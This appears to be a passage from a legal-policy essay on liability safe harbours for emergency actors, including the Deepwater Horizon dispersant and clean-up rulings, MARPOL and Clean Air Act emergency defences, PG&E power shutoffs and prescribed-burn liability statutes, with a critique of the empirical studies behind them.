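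There was little factual basis for the fear that manufacturers would refuse to supply dispersant. Barbier noted that a shortage was "more than a theoretical problem", because the coordinator had twice written to Nalco's suppliers asking for as much of the ingredients as they could provide. But the letters, as he described them, show only that the response had nearly exhausted the supply, not that anybody was holding back for fear of a lawsuit. Corexit had stayed on the EPA's list for the twenty years after Congress passed the clause with its injury exclusion, and Nalco supplied it in 2010 without knowing that a judge would later protect the company. It is reasonable to guess that Nalco may not have foreseen suits on this scale and might now hesitate to supply dispersant, but the ruling offers no evidence for this.

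A Nalco employee had raised a concern that BP's air-monitoring plan would not by itself ensure proper protection for people breathing Corexit, and Nalco's witness believed that nobody had told the government. Barbier still found that Nalco had met the listing rules. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had been taking its own air samples. It required respirators on vessels near the source but judged them unnecessary for most shoreline work because they carried health risks in hot weather. Federal officials had therefore considered workers' need for respiratory protection, but during the response and not when the EPA listed the product.

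On 28 November 2012 Barbier permanently dismissed the claims against Nalco. He stressed that he had not decided whether Corexit was toxic or defective, and that the ruling did not affect BP's liability.

### The clean-up companies

Thirteen companies that had sprayed dispersant, collected boom or managed parts of the response were still defendants. They relied mainly on derivative immunity, under which a private firm shares the government's protection when it does what the government validly told it to do. The principle goes back to *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the Army and the altered current washed away part of the plaintiff's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will.

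Barbier had already indicated that the companies would be immune if they had followed federal directions, but the plaintiffs' affidavits were vague about whether any company had strayed from them. He therefore set up a screening procedure in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Pre-Trial Order No. 57* (2014). Each claimant who wanted to continue had to swear to when, where and how the exposure happened and which company caused it, and to give specific evidence that the company had violated or exceeded a federal instruction.

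This was a lot to ask of a deckhand, because the instructions were in daily action plans that went to command posts, and few people hauling boom are likely to have read them. Some plaintiffs asked Barbier to wait until the government answered their requests for documents. He refused because waiting would defeat the purpose of the screening. Still, their lawyers could have questioned federal officials about this issue during a period that had ended more than two years earlier.

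Most claimants sent in nothing. Of the 102 questionnaires returned, 38 came from people already bound by BP's medical settlement, 53 were late, blank or incomplete, and 11 were complete and on time. In January 2016 Barbier attached a draft ruling to the same court's *Order to Show Cause* (2016) and invited objections. Eight plaintiffs responded. On 16 February he overruled their objections and dismissed every claim against the thirteen companies except those of the 11 claimants who had answered fully and on time.

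The draft rested on two kinds of immunity and on pre-emption. Congress had made the federal government immune for actions relating to its spill-response plans, and that immunity extended to firms acting under its direction. The government is also immune from suits over decisions that involve judgement about public policy, such as whether to accept some harm to deep water to protect the marshes, and this protection extended to the firms too. Lexis Legal News' *Oil Spill MDL Judge Dismisses Majority Of Claims Against Responder Defendants* (2016) reported both immunities as grounds for the final ruling. The companies had a stronger case than Nalco on pre-emption, because the law required them to obey the coordinator. If maritime law then made them liable for obeying, they could not comply with both laws.

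A columnist in a magazine on Marine Link observed that the responder clause's own immunity terms "never really came into play". Barbier instead applied derivative immunity, which depends on whether the responder stayed within its orders, while protection under the clause depends on how badly the responder behaved. If the clause were the only protection, a careless crew that followed the coordinator's plan would owe damages to the deckhand with the broken arm, because the clause doesn't cover injury claims. On Barbier's reasoning, the crew would owe him nothing. But a company that broke a federal safety rule could lose derivative immunity even if nobody showed gross negligence.

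Two of the last 11 claimants avoided dismissal in this way. Barbier dismissed the other nine claimants' cases in the same court's *Order & Reasons* (2016), dated 2 August. Six had not opposed the motion. A seventh, who lived near the coast and had smelled fumes, did not identify any clean-up company. The other two had blamed BP or other firms in their questionnaires and tried too late to add the clean-up companies.

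Nathan Fitzgerald worked for the contractor DRC Emergency Services on boats that recovered oil-soaked boom. He died in April 2012, and his parents blamed the exposure for his leukaemia. His father swore that DRC had given him no protective equipment. An OSHA chart for the response required at least an apron, sleeves or trousers made of barrier material for retrieving boom offshore, and DRC admitted that employers had to provide any required equipment. If the father was right, DRC had disobeyed a federal directive, so Barbier let the claim proceed. He also let Joseph Brown's claim proceed. Brown said DRC's representatives told him not to wear protective gear while his boat was under charter to DRC. His case was less clear because his contract called him an independent contractor and made BP responsible for the equipment. Neither ruling decided whether the chemicals had caused illness.

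Fitzgerald's claim survived because OSHA had specified what workers should wear for each task. If the chart had not covered boom, his parents could not have shown that a directive was violated, however unreasonable it was to send him out unprotected. When protection from liability depends on following instructions, the quality of those instructions matters a great deal, and officials have to write them in a hurry during a disaster.

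### A gap mended, or a protection that Congress withheld?

People in the spill-response industry welcomed the February ruling. Marine Link's *Oil Spill Response* (2016) called it well reasoned and expected it to settle the matter for the foreseeable future. The article conceded, however, that Barbier had "sidestepped" the clause's limits on injury and gross negligence, and that district court rulings do not bind other courts. Marine News (2016) wrote that he had adopted all of the defence lawyers' "novel arguments".

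The argument for the ruling is that the exclusion of injury claims left a gap large enough to defeat the clause's purpose. Spraying chemicals for three months, in hot weather and around hastily assembled crews, will produce injury claims whether or not anyone was careless. A firm that joins the response must obey the coordinator, so it can't avoid the claims by choosing a gentler method. Making it pay for the coordinator's choice seems unfair, and a firm that expected to pay might refuse to join. Derivative immunity was also fifty years old when Congress wrote the clause, and nothing in the clause abolishes it. On this view the clause adds to the older defences. It still matters in smaller spills, where the government may merely monitor a clean-up and a firm can't claim to have been under orders.

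The case against barring injury claims starts with the fact that Congress knew lawsuits might deter responders. The conference report gives this as the reason for the clause, and the same clause excludes personal injury. Congress evidently weighed the fear of lawsuits against the interests of injured people and chose not to bar their claims. A judge who bars them because lawsuits might deter responders is weighing the same interests again and reaching a different result. According to the 2022 Marine Link commentary, responders had also asked for broader immunity for years without getting it, partly because some people wanted to preserve compensation for victims of gross negligence.

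Barbier's treatment of BP makes this objection harder to answer. The response had left about 1,700 boom anchors on the seabed, and in 2011 the coordinator decided to leave them there. Nearly five years after the spill, an oyster boat's rake caught on two of them, and three men on board said the jolt had injured them. BP argued that it had only followed the coordinator's directive, and much the same argument had worked for the clean-up companies. In the same court's *Winkler et al v. BP Exploration & Production, Inc* (2016), Barbier rejected it because Congress had "explicitly declined to extend this immunity to a responsible party". Congress had declined just as explicitly to extend it to personal injury, but that exclusion made no difference in Nalco's case.

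There are two ways to reconcile the decisions. First, the clause both denies responsible parties protection and makes them liable for what others escape, and Barbier relied on the sentence imposing that liability in *Winkler*. No equivalent sentence makes responders liable for injuries. Second, the law requires a responsible party to take part in the clean-up, so fear of lawsuits can't keep it away, although Barbier did not make this point. These arguments work fairly well for the clean-up companies but look strained for Nalco.

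Nobody ordered Nalco to use that formula or to sell it. The plaintiffs had cited New York rulings that allowed suits against petrol companies over a fuel additive, even though the EPA had approved the additive as one of several options. Barbier distinguished those rulings because the petrol companies had picked the additive themselves, whereas a federal official picked Corexit during an emergency. That is a good reason not to blame Nalco for the decision to spray, but a weaker reason to excuse it from responsibility for what was in the product. To justify excusing that too, Barbier needed his prediction that manufacturers would otherwise refuse to sell.

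Nalco had also pleaded derivative immunity, which Barbier did not reach because he found the claims pre-empted. The Supreme Court set the test for manufacturers in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a military helicopter. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Nalco might have struggled with that test, because the EPA had listed Corexit without approving it, and the unreported worry about masks would have become a central issue.

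Both outcomes also leave injured people worse off than a broader clause would have. The Gulf workers could not seek payment from the government, as the owner of the lost land in *Yearsley* could, because the government was immune too. The transfer provision does not obviously help them either, because it moves to the responsible party only the damages that others escape under the clause itself, and Nalco and the clean-up companies escaped under other rules. This mattered less in 2010, because BP was itself a defendant and had the money to settle. It would matter a good deal after a spill from a ship whose owner had gone bankrupt.

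Congress could give responders the protection that Barbier gave them by deleting only the injury exclusion from the clause. The responsible party would then owe the deckhand for his arm, as it already owes the oyster grower for the bed. The 2022 Marine Link commentary instead proposed that Congress treat responders like federal employees, so that injured people would have to sue the United States. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which governs those suits, keeps the government immune for policy judgements like the choice of dispersant. A worker made ill by the dispersant the coordinator chose would then probably have no claim against either the responder or the government.

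## Can the party that created the danger be protected too?

Congress withheld the oil-spill responders' protection from responsible parties such as BP, and the sudden-emergency doctrine excludes defendants whose carelessness helped cause the emergency. But the operator of a dangerous thing is often the only one who can make it safe, as when a refinery's staff shut down its furnaces, a ship's master orders the crew to pump oil overboard, or a utility switches off its own power lines. An AI developer that withdraws a faulty model is arguably in the same position. These steps can harm other people, and lawmakers and judges have excused some of them.

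### An operator pays either way

Unlike an outside rescuer, an operator usually can't avoid liability by doing nothing, because it may have to pay for the disaster it failed to prevent. In another invented example, pressure is building in a chemical tank. Releasing gas now would do $10,000 of harm to the neighbours. Holding it in carries a 5 per cent chance of an explosion that would do $1 million of damage, an expected harm of $50,000. An operator that must pay for either outcome will release the gas even without a safe harbour.

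The answer changes if the operator won't pay for the explosion in full. A company with only 100 in assets expects to lose 5 by holding the gas in and 10 by releasing it, so it holds it in. Excusing the release would solve this but weaken the operator's reason to prevent the danger in the first place. Suppose servicing a valve costs 2 and would have removed a one-in-two chance of needing the release, avoiding 5 in expected harm. An operator that pays for its releases would service the valve, but one that the law always excuses would save 2 by not servicing it.

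### Oil discharged to save a ship

Annex I of MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, restricts the oil that ships may discharge into the sea. According to the treaty text on acts.co.za, the restrictions do not apply to a discharge "necessary" to secure a ship's safety or to save life at sea. They also do not apply when oil escapes because of damage to the ship or its equipment, provided the crew took all reasonable precautions to prevent or minimise the discharge once they knew of it. This second exception fails if the owner or master intended to cause damage, or acted recklessly while knowing that damage would probably result. British regulations from 2019 use nearly the same wording.

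The life-saving exception has no fault condition. On its wording, a master who runs a tanker aground through careless navigation may still pump oil overboard if this is necessary to stop the ship breaking up with the crew aboard. This is generous to careless masters, but a fault condition could lead a master who knew he was to blame to risk the crew to avoid liability for the discharge. A government can punish the careless navigation separately.

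The exception lifts only the restrictions on discharging oil. It does not address compensation, so it does not protect the shipowner from claims by fishermen whose catch the oil ruins. The shipowner in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* likewise had to pay for the damage to the dock.

### Emergency emissions and the Clean Air Act

Large factories and power plants in the United States need a permit under title V of the Clean Air Act, which gathers the pollution limits that apply to them into one document. An operator that exceeds a limit breaks the law even if it was careful, and both the government and private citizens can sue for penalties. In 1992 the EPA created a defence for emergencies, and in 1996 it extended the defence to permits that the federal government issues itself. The text is back in force since EPA's *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026). An operator has to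 prove four things:

- an emergency occurred, and the operator can identify its cause;
- the plant was running properly at the time;
- the operator took all reasonable steps to minimise the excess emissions;
- it notified the permitting authority within two working days, describing the emergency and its response.

Under the rule, an emergency is a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable event beyond the operator's control that requires immediate action to restore normal operation. Excess emissions don't count to the extent that bad design, a lack of preventive maintenance, careless operation or operator error caused them, so a release caused by an unserviced valve would not qualify. In effect, the rule replaces strict liability with something close to negligence and makes the operator prove that it took care. It applies only to actions for breaching limits based on what pollution-control technology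 can achieve, so its wording does not cover a neighbour's ordinary claim for damages.

The EPA removed the emergency defence in 2023 for legal reasons. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews nationwide EPA rules, had struck down a defence for cement plants because it restricted judges' power to set penalties. The EPA concluded that the emergency defence had the same flaw. Alternatively, it argued, the defence was an exemption, which would violate the Clean Air Act's requirement that emission limits apply continuously.

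The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments on 5 September 2025. In *SSM Litigation Group v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Rao (2025) relied on a 2024 decision distinguishing defences that defeat liability from those that only limit the remedies for a proven violation. Only a defence that limits remedies intrudes on judges' power over penalties, and the emergency defence defeats liability. The EPA had already conceded this point. On continuity, Rao reasoned that an affirmative defence leaves the limit in force, because otherwise the operator would have nothing to defend against.

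The court reversed the removal because the EPA had "offered no independent policy rationale" for it, but did not decide whether the defence was a good idea. The EPA restored the old text on 1 June 2026 without inviting public comment, reasoning that it was only carrying out the court's order. The National Law Review suggested that the ruling could also affect defences in states' own air-quality plans.

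### Does the defence reward poor maintenance?

Environmental groups argued in comments recorded in EPA's *Removal of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Provisions* (2023) that excess emissions often result from operator errors, poor plant design and neglected maintenance, and that the defence left companies without a reason to invest in preventing accidents. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Restores Emergency Related Affirmative Defense for Exceeding Emissions Limits* criticised the defence's reinstatement for weakening the incentive to control emissions. When the EPA announced the reinstatement, it still encouraged companies to invest in maintenance and prevention, according to DRG News' *EPA withdraws 2023 affirmative defense rule* (2026).

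Although the EPA was removing the emergency defence, it thought the environmental groups' complaints were about broader defences for equipment malfunctions. The emergency defence already excluded neglected maintenance and bad design. That is a good reply in principle, but an enforcer who doubts the operator's account has to test it against logs that the operator wrote.

Even if the exclusions work perfectly, the defence probably weakens companies' incentive to protect their plants from emergencies. An industry commenter objected that without the defence, companies might have to invest in such protection, which is what the environmental groups wanted. A company that pays for every excess emission has reason to buy a back-up generator whenever it costs less than the penalties it would avoid, while a company with the defence only needs equipment good enough to count as properly designed and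 run.

Industry's strongest argument was that fear of liability would cause bad decisions in an emergency. Some commenters warned that staff would be less willing to shut down a failing system, risking a catastrophic accident. Others predicted that plants would shut down too early and cause shortages. The EPA doubted that removing the defence would change these decisions much, because operators could never be sure of proving it afterwards. Enforcers could also choose not to sue, and judges had to consider good-faith efforts to comply when setting penalties. Commenters pointed out that private citizens could still sue even if the EPA didn't.

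Neither side had much evidence. As far as the EPA knew, companies had "rarely, if ever" asserted the defence in enforcement proceedings. It could still have had some effect if enforcers dropped cases they expected to lose because of it. But it is hard to believe that the defence encouraged neglect, or that removing or restoring it changed behaviour very much.

Oddly, the defence could protect a company whose equipment failed but not one that stepped in to help. If a power plant exceeded its limits to prevent a blackout after another plant failed, the EPA thought the defence would usually not apply, because the emergency was at the other plant. Congress dealt with part of this problem separately, by excusing plants from environmental rules where necessary to obey an emergency order from the Department of Energy.

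### Cutting the power to prevent a fire

Power lines can start wildfires when strong winds blow them down onto dry vegetation. California utilities therefore sometimes shut off the power in dangerous weather, a measure they call a Public Safety Power Shutoff. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) did this repeatedly in the autumn of 2019. Anthony Gantner of St. Helena had no electricity for eight or nine days, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs*. He sued on behalf of customers, claiming $2.5 billion for spoiled food, uninhabitable homes, and the loss of phone service, running water and business.

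The Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, had been slow to accept shutoffs. In 2009 it rejected a programme that San Diego's utility had proposed. It issued guidelines for that utility in 2012 and extended them to every investor-owned electric utility in the state in 2018, after what was then the most destructive wildfire season on record. Utilities must treat a shutoff as a last resort and use it only if the reduced fire risk outweighs the danger of losing power. They must also warn customers, plan to limit the harm and report to the commission afterwards.

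Gantner alleged that PG&E had neglected its grid for decades and that this neglect had made the 2019 shutoffs necessary. He did not claim that PG&E had broken the commission's rules in carrying them out.

The California Supreme Court unanimously barred the suit on 20 November 2023. Section 1759 of the state's Public Utilities Code prevents courts from interfering with the commission's work. Justice Liu (2023) explained in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* that the commission wanted utilities to decide on shutoffs by comparing risks to public safety, and that the prospect of damages might distort that comparison. A jury would also have had to judge why PG&E cut the power and whether it could have avoided the shutoff. The commission already reviewed shutoffs based on conditions at the time of the decision, not on decades of earlier maintenance.

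Gantner objected that utilities would "get a free pass for their own negligence". Liu replied that customers could complain to the commission, seek orders against a utility and comment on its annual fire-prevention plan. The commission could also impose penalties, but Liu accepted that it could not award damages and that some customers might therefore go uncompensated. He left that problem to the legislature.

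The ruling is persuasive as a reading of section 1759, which the court had applied similarly before. In *Hartwell*, for instance, the court barred claims against water suppliers over contamination within the regulator's limits. But this reasoning gives little guidance to states without such a statute, because it is about how courts and a regulator divide their work, not whether utilities deserve protection.

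Liu listed faster grid maintenance among the ways the suit might interfere with the commission, because the commission sets electricity rates with a certain amount of maintenance in mind. This reasoning is also uncomfortable, because better maintenance was the main good that Gantner's suit could have done. It does make some sense, since customers pay for maintenance through their bills and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

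*Gantner* also encourages too many shutoffs unless the commission supervises utilities closely. A utility that leaves the power on may have to pay for a fire, but it now has much less to fear from customers if it cuts the power. The commission found that in 2019 PG&E had failed to identify the safety risks of its shutoffs or weigh them against the benefits. PG&E had also failed to give advance notice to about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 in its scheme for people with medical needs. Its website had broken down and its online outage maps were wrong. The commission fined PG&E $106 million for the failures of notice and information, less than a twentieth of what Gantner had claimed, though no court tested his figure. It addressed the failure to weigh the risks through electricity rates instead, because it did not want to discourage necessary shutoffs.

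The court left open whether customers could sue over a shutoff that broke the commission's rules. Someone who depended on a medical device and received no warning may therefore have a better claim than Gantner did. The court also did not decide whether a narrower suit over negligent maintenance could proceed, or whether PG&E's terms of service would have protected it anyway.

### Following an approved wildfire plan

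Some states have protected utilities from claims over the fires themselves. PacifiCorp, an electric utility, asked regulators in Idaho and four other western states to limit its liability, and Idaho's commission was the first to decide. Boise State Public Radio (2024) reported that the commission refused, partly because the proposal would have spared the company noneconomic damages (for losses such as pain and distress) even when it was negligent. The commission also said that limiting the liability of a monopoly providing a public service would not benefit the public.

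Idaho's legislators were more receptive in 2025. Finney, a reporter for Idaho Reports, wrote that a sponsor of the bill cited Californian fires that could bankrupt utilities and Oregon juries that had awarded millions of dollars. He summarised the bill as removing liability for companies that followed an approved wildfire plan. The Idaho Legislature's *Wildfire Standard of Care Act* is milder than that. It creates a rebuttable presumption that a utility was not negligent if it reasonably implemented its approved plan with respect to the cause of the fire, so injured people can still try to prove negligence. The Montana Legislature's *HB 490* (2025) gives "certain civil liability protections" to utilities that substantially followed an approved plan.

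The presumption probably makes the approved plan the starting point for a jury. If the plan requires crews to inspect a line every two years and the line fails after 18 months, the plaintiff has to explain why following the plan was careless. The merit of the protection therefore depends on the quality of the plan. The Idaho Legislature gave the commission six months to approve or reject each plan and told it to consider public safety, feasibility and cost. A plan that leaves out an expensive but worthwhile precaution could pass that review and then help the utility in court.

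The plans also give the regulator some control over maintenance before anything goes wrong, unlike the Clean Air Act defence. Idaho requires regulated utilities to submit them, but cooperatives and city-owned systems can choose whether to do so. The commission has already approved a plan from Avista, another utility, according to T&D World's *Idaho PUC approves Avista wildfire mitigation plan*.

Idaho's presumption does not seem to cover losses from a shutoff. It concerns the cause of a wildfire and the plan in force when the fire ignited, and a successful shutoff prevents the fire. A shopkeeper suing over spoiled food would probably not have to overcome the presumption, but would face other obstacles, such as the utility's terms of service. Idaho has therefore reduced the utility's risk from fires, while California reduced its risk from shutoffs. A utility that can rely on its plan after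 a fire has less reason to cut the power when the plan does not call for it.

### What the operator must show

Three conditions recur in these regimes: the operator did not cause the emergency through its own fault, it minimised the harm, and it reported promptly. Only the Clean Air Act defence requires all three.

| Regime | Does earlier fault matter? | Must the operator limit the harm? | Must it report? |
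|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL, discharge to save a ship or life | No | The discharge must be necessary | Not under the exception itself |
| MARPOL, discharge after damage | Only intent or recklessness | Yes, by all reasonable precautions | Not under the exception itself |
| Clean Air Act emergency defence | Yes, and it defeats the defence | Yes, by all reasonable steps | Within two working days |
| California power shutoffs | Not in a suit like Gantner's | Yes, under the commission's rules | Warning to customers and a report after each shutoff |

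The duty to minimise harm is the least controversial, because it applies to something the operator can still control. Prompt reporting lets inspectors examine the plant and question staff while the evidence is fresh, but a notice two days after a release comes too late to protect the people who were breathing the gas. Californian utilities have to warn customers of a power shutoff as soon as practicable, which gives someone with a ventilator time to find a place with power. Advance warning is a better model wherever the operator can foresee the harm.

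The fault condition is harder to get right. It gives operators a reason to service the valve, but it doesn't help once they have neglected it. If the company with 100 in assets and pressure building in its tank neglected the valve, it knows the defence will fail, so releasing the gas still costs it 10 and holding it in still costs 5 on average. It therefore holds the gas in and risks an explosion, and the defence does nothing at the plant where a release is most urgently needed.

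MARPOL's life-saving exception suggests a way around this. The law could excuse the release whatever had caused the danger, and fine the company for neglecting the valve whether or not it ever released any gas. The company would have nothing to gain by holding the gas in, but would still have a reason to service the valve. The fine would have to be large enough, and likely enough, to make neglect unprofitable. Inspectors would also have to find neglected valves themselves, because no lawsuit over a release would bring out the maintenance records.

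## Do safe harbours change what people do?

The brush-burning contractor in the earlier example responds to every change in the law because it considers only money, but real landowners may never have read the statute. Prescribed fire, or planned burning, is a good way to check whether they respond anyway, because American states hold burners to different standards, several have lowered theirs to encourage burning, and some keep good records of burning on private land.

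The evidence that people burn more under a lower standard is fairly good. The evidence is weaker on whether they burn less carefully, and weaker still on whether the extra burning leaves the public better off.

### How burners qualify for protection

Florida was the first southeastern state to reform its burning law. From 1990 it required a certified burn manager on site and a written plan setting out the weather, crew and equipment for the burn, but burners were still liable for simple negligence. After the 1998 wildfires, the legislature added requirements for crew, equipment and firebreaks, and in return offered more protection. Since 1999, burners who meet every requirement have owed damages only for gross negligence, while those who miss any remain liable for simple negligence. The clause covers landowners and their agents, and applies to smoke as well as fire; the Florida District Court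 of Appeal (2014) quoted it in a dispute over a burn in Tate's Hell State Forest. This protection works much like the safe harbour that protected the contractor only if it hired the extra crew.

Georgia requires much less. Since 2000, a burner there has needed only a permit from the state's foresters to qualify for the gross-negligence standard. The Georgia Department of Natural Resources' *Georgia Prescribed Fire Liability Summary* (2024) describes gross negligence as failing to use "even a slight degree of care" and mentions firebreaks, a burn plan and patrols of the burned area as evidence that can defeat such a claim. According to Frey's *Managed burning of forests* (2024), Georgia courts have held that judges can dismiss a suit before trial if the burn complied with the statute and there is some evidence of care. A contractor that cut a firebreak but left out the water truck would probably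 win without facing a jury, so in practice Georgia's rule comes close to full immunity.

Other states ask burners for training and planning but give them little in return. *Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) reviewed the statutes of the southeastern states, including the five in the table below. All five required a permit.

| State | Liability standard | Certified burn manager | Written burn plan | Adequate crew and firebreaks |
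|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Gross negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia | Gross negligence | No | No | No |
| Alabama | Simple negligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| North Carolina | Simple negligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Carolina | Simple negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last three states, a landowner who takes the training faces the same liability standard as one who doesn't, so Wonkka and colleagues see little incentive to take it. Supporters of a 2012 bill in Tennessee wanted to make trained burners liable only for gross negligence, and the state's House of Representatives passed it with one vote against. Days before the Senate hearing, a catastrophic escaped burn in Colorado made the front pages. Opponents argued that the bill would leave burners unaccountable, and its supporters accepted a simple negligence standard to save the training programme.

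Texas goes further than Florida in one respect. Frey describes its rule as the closest he knows to no liability, but it applies only if a certified and insured burn manager supervises the burn.

California has relaxed its liability standard for only one cost of an escaped burn, the state's bill to the landowner for putting it out. UC ANR Fire Network's *Prescribed Fire Liability in California* (2026) describes a winter burn in Monterey County that escaped although the landowner had a permit from the local air quality district. It burned about 190 acres over four days and required a costly state response. Agri-Pulse's *New prescribed burning laws offer more resources for landowners* reported that under a new statute, SB 332, landowners would owe such costs only if they had been grossly negligent. The change does not affect neighbours' claims for their own losses.

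### More burning on one side of the border

Wonkka and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border where the liability standard changes. Landowners on either side of the Georgia-Alabama border, for example, have much the same weather, vegetation and terrain. Comparing whole states would show little about the law's effect, because Florida's pinewoods and North Carolina's mountains would burn differently under any law.

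The researchers collected permits for burns on private land from 2008 to 2013, leaving out piles of debris, farm fields and land clearing for construction. They divided the permitted area by each county's area of private forest, range and pasture. Averaged over the six years, landowners burned 7.6 per cent of this land in the gross-negligence counties and 4.1 per cent in the simple-negligence counties. These averages are not adjusted for differences in income, education or population density.

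| Year | Burned under gross negligence | Burned under simple negligence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6.6% | 1.7% | 4.9 |
| 2009 | 8.9% | 4.8% | 4.1 |
| 2010 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 4.2 |
| 2011 | 7.7% | 4.3% | 3.4 |
| 2012 | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| 2013 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 2.1 |

By these averages, landowners burned about 85 per cent more land under the lower standard. The paper's other estimates differ from this figure and from each other. One puts the difference at 9.72 per cent, or 7,919 hectares. If that means percentage points, it is more than the whole share burned in the gross-negligence counties, and if it means a relative increase, it is far below 85 per cent. For 2013 the researchers give both 9 per cent and 64 per cent, but their averages for that year imply 2.1 percentage points, or 44 per cent. Adjusting for factors such as income could change the estimate, but probably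 not by this much.

They also calculate that a switch to gross negligence would add 7,388 hectares of burning per county per year. With a gap of 3.5 percentage points, that would require about 211,000 hectares of private forest, range and pasture per county, more land than most counties in these states contain. A mix-up between hectares and acres would explain the figure. *Legal Barriers to Prescribed Burning* (Russell, Wonkka and colleagues, 2022), a summary for landowners that shares three authors with the original paper, gives 7,100 acres. The California Fire Science Consortium's *Easing Prescribed Fire Liability* (2020) repeats the figure of nearly 10 per cent. The raw averages are safest to use.

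It is also uncertain how much of the gap the law caused. The data begin nine years after Florida lowered its standard and eight years after Georgia did, so they can't show whether landowners on that side of the border already burned more. State forestry agencies also differ in how much they teach and promote burning, and their work stops at the border too. And states where people burn a lot may be the ones that pass such laws. Florida acted after a terrible fire season, and associations of burners in Oklahoma and Texas have pushed through legislation. Legislators respond to the whole state, not just its border counties, so comparing border counties weakens this last objection but doesn't remove it.

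Permits are an imperfect measure of burning, since some landowners get one and then don't burn. Wonkka and colleagues assume that this happens equally often on both sides of a border, which is reasonable. But in Georgia, protection depends on having a permit, so a landowner who might have burned without one in Alabama has more reason to apply. Part of the gap could therefore come from more applications, not more burning. This matters because the result probably comes mostly from Georgia, which borders all three simple-negligence states, while Florida borders only one of them, Alabama.

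The gap also shrank by more than half between 2008 and 2013. Wonkka and colleagues attributed this to drought, which may have stopped the extra burns that only a protected landowner would attempt. But from 2009 to 2013 the share burned under simple negligence didn't fall, and the whole decline was under gross negligence. To explain this, drought would have to have held back landowners on one side of a border but not their neighbours on the other.

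Even so, the lower standard probably increased burning. The gap appeared every year, in both the number of permitted fires and the area burned. An effect about half the size of the measured difference would still be large for a change in a liability standard.

Wonkka and colleagues found no sign that requiring burn plans, certified managers and firebreaks reduced burning. If that holds, states could follow Florida rather than Georgia and attach safety conditions without reducing burning. But Georgia was the only one of the five states that required just a permit, so the test can't separate the effect of the requirements from anything else unusual about Georgia. Russell and colleagues told landowners that such requirements do not inhibit burning, which is more than the data can support.

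### Whether burners take less care

The statutes are meant to encourage more burning, but burners who no longer fear a finding of simple negligence may also do without extra crew. Yoder tested his model on federal records of American wildfires from 1970 to 2002, excluding 1986 to 1995, for which the records of escaped burns were almost completely missing. He compared states by their liability rules, controlling for land values, population, vegetation and how prone each state was to other wildfires.

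On private land, strict-liability states had about 12 per cent fewer escaped burns each year than comparable states with negligence rules. The total area the escapes burned and their total cost in damage and firefighting were both more than 90 per cent lower. This fits Yoder's prediction that a stricter rule reduces escapes. But he had no count of the burns people lit, so he couldn't calculate an escape rate. Landowners in strict-liability states may have burned more carefully or just lit fewer burns.

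The size of individual escapes is better evidence of how careful burners are, because it doesn't depend directly on how many burns people light. Under strict liability, the average escape was about eight acres smaller and cost about $5,600 less. Burners may have kept more people and equipment on hand, or they may have attempted only small, easy fires.

Yoder also used federal land as a check, because federal employees who burn it are subject to federal law, whatever the state's liability rule. If strict-liability states were damper or had better fire crews, escapes from federal land should also have been fewer and smaller there. He found no such pattern for civil liability, and his 2008 journal article reports the same contrast between private and federal land. The check wasn't perfect, because escapes from federal land did tend to be fewer and smaller in states with criminal penalties for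 negligent burning, which he had not predicted.

The strict-liability estimate also depends on only three of the four strict-liability states, because the database had no fires from Connecticut.

The comparison between gross and simple negligence is more relevant to safe harbours, but the evidence on it is thin. Yoder expected more and worse escapes under gross negligence. Among all private burns, most of his estimates were not statistically significant, and the two that were ran against his expectation. Among burns that contractors lit on private land in southern states, gross negligence was associated with more or worse escapes on four of his five measures, but only one of those results was significant. Laws that set up certified burn managers were associated with fewer or smaller escapes on all five measures, four of them significantly. These results modestly support Florida's version,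 which combines the lower standard with training and planning.

Wonkka and colleagues summarise the 2008 article more strongly, saying that gross-negligence states had more escapes than simple-negligence states but that damage and firefighting costs were no higher. More escapes would not show that anyone had become careless, because landowners might respond to a lower standard by lighting more burns. If 1.5 per cent of burns escape, 1,000 burns produce 15 escapes, and 1,850 burns lit just as carefully produce about 28.

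Safe harbours may also change how much care neighbours take. Wonkka and colleagues suggest that people who expect less compensation will clear brush around their houses and build with fire-resistant materials. This is plausible for neighbours who know the law, but the paper offers no measurements of it.

### How likely a lawsuit really is

Landowners commonly say that they don't burn because they fear being sued. Miller and Telesetsky (2026), in *Prescribed Fire Liability and Administration in Western States*, also blame "antiquated liability standards" for making widespread burning difficult. Weir, Kreuter and colleagues (2019), in *Liability and Prescribed Fire*, argue that the fear is mostly mistaken, and they collected what records they could find:

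- Federal agencies lit 16,626 burns in 2012, and 0.8 per cent escaped.
- Members of burn associations in the southern Great Plains, who help each other with burns, lit 1,094 between 1995 and 2012. Sixteen escaped, or 1.5 per cent.
- Burners who reported to a website run by an Oklahoma association listed 1,290 burns from 2015 to 2018. Forty-two escaped, or 3.3 per cent.

Weir and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of burns escape. The federal figure fits this, as do two other sets of records they cite. Weir had three escapes in 1,176 burns, and two private contractors reported none in more than 2,200. The association members and the website's users had higher rates. More importantly, the researchers found no insurance claims or lawsuits in any of the private records.

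Together these private records cover about 5,500 burns, though they probably overlap somewhat. When something has not happened in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by n, which here is about one lawsuit in 1,800 burns. If the average claim were $1 million (an invented figure), the expected cost would be at most about $550 a burn. That isn't trivial for a rancher clearing a small pasture, but it is much less than the ruin landowners say they fear.

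The records probably understate the risks of burning. People who volunteer reports to a burners' website are likely to be keen and competent, and someone involved in a lawsuit has good reason not to report. Weir trains burners for a living, and Wonkka and Kreuter are among his co-authors, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers who favour more burning.

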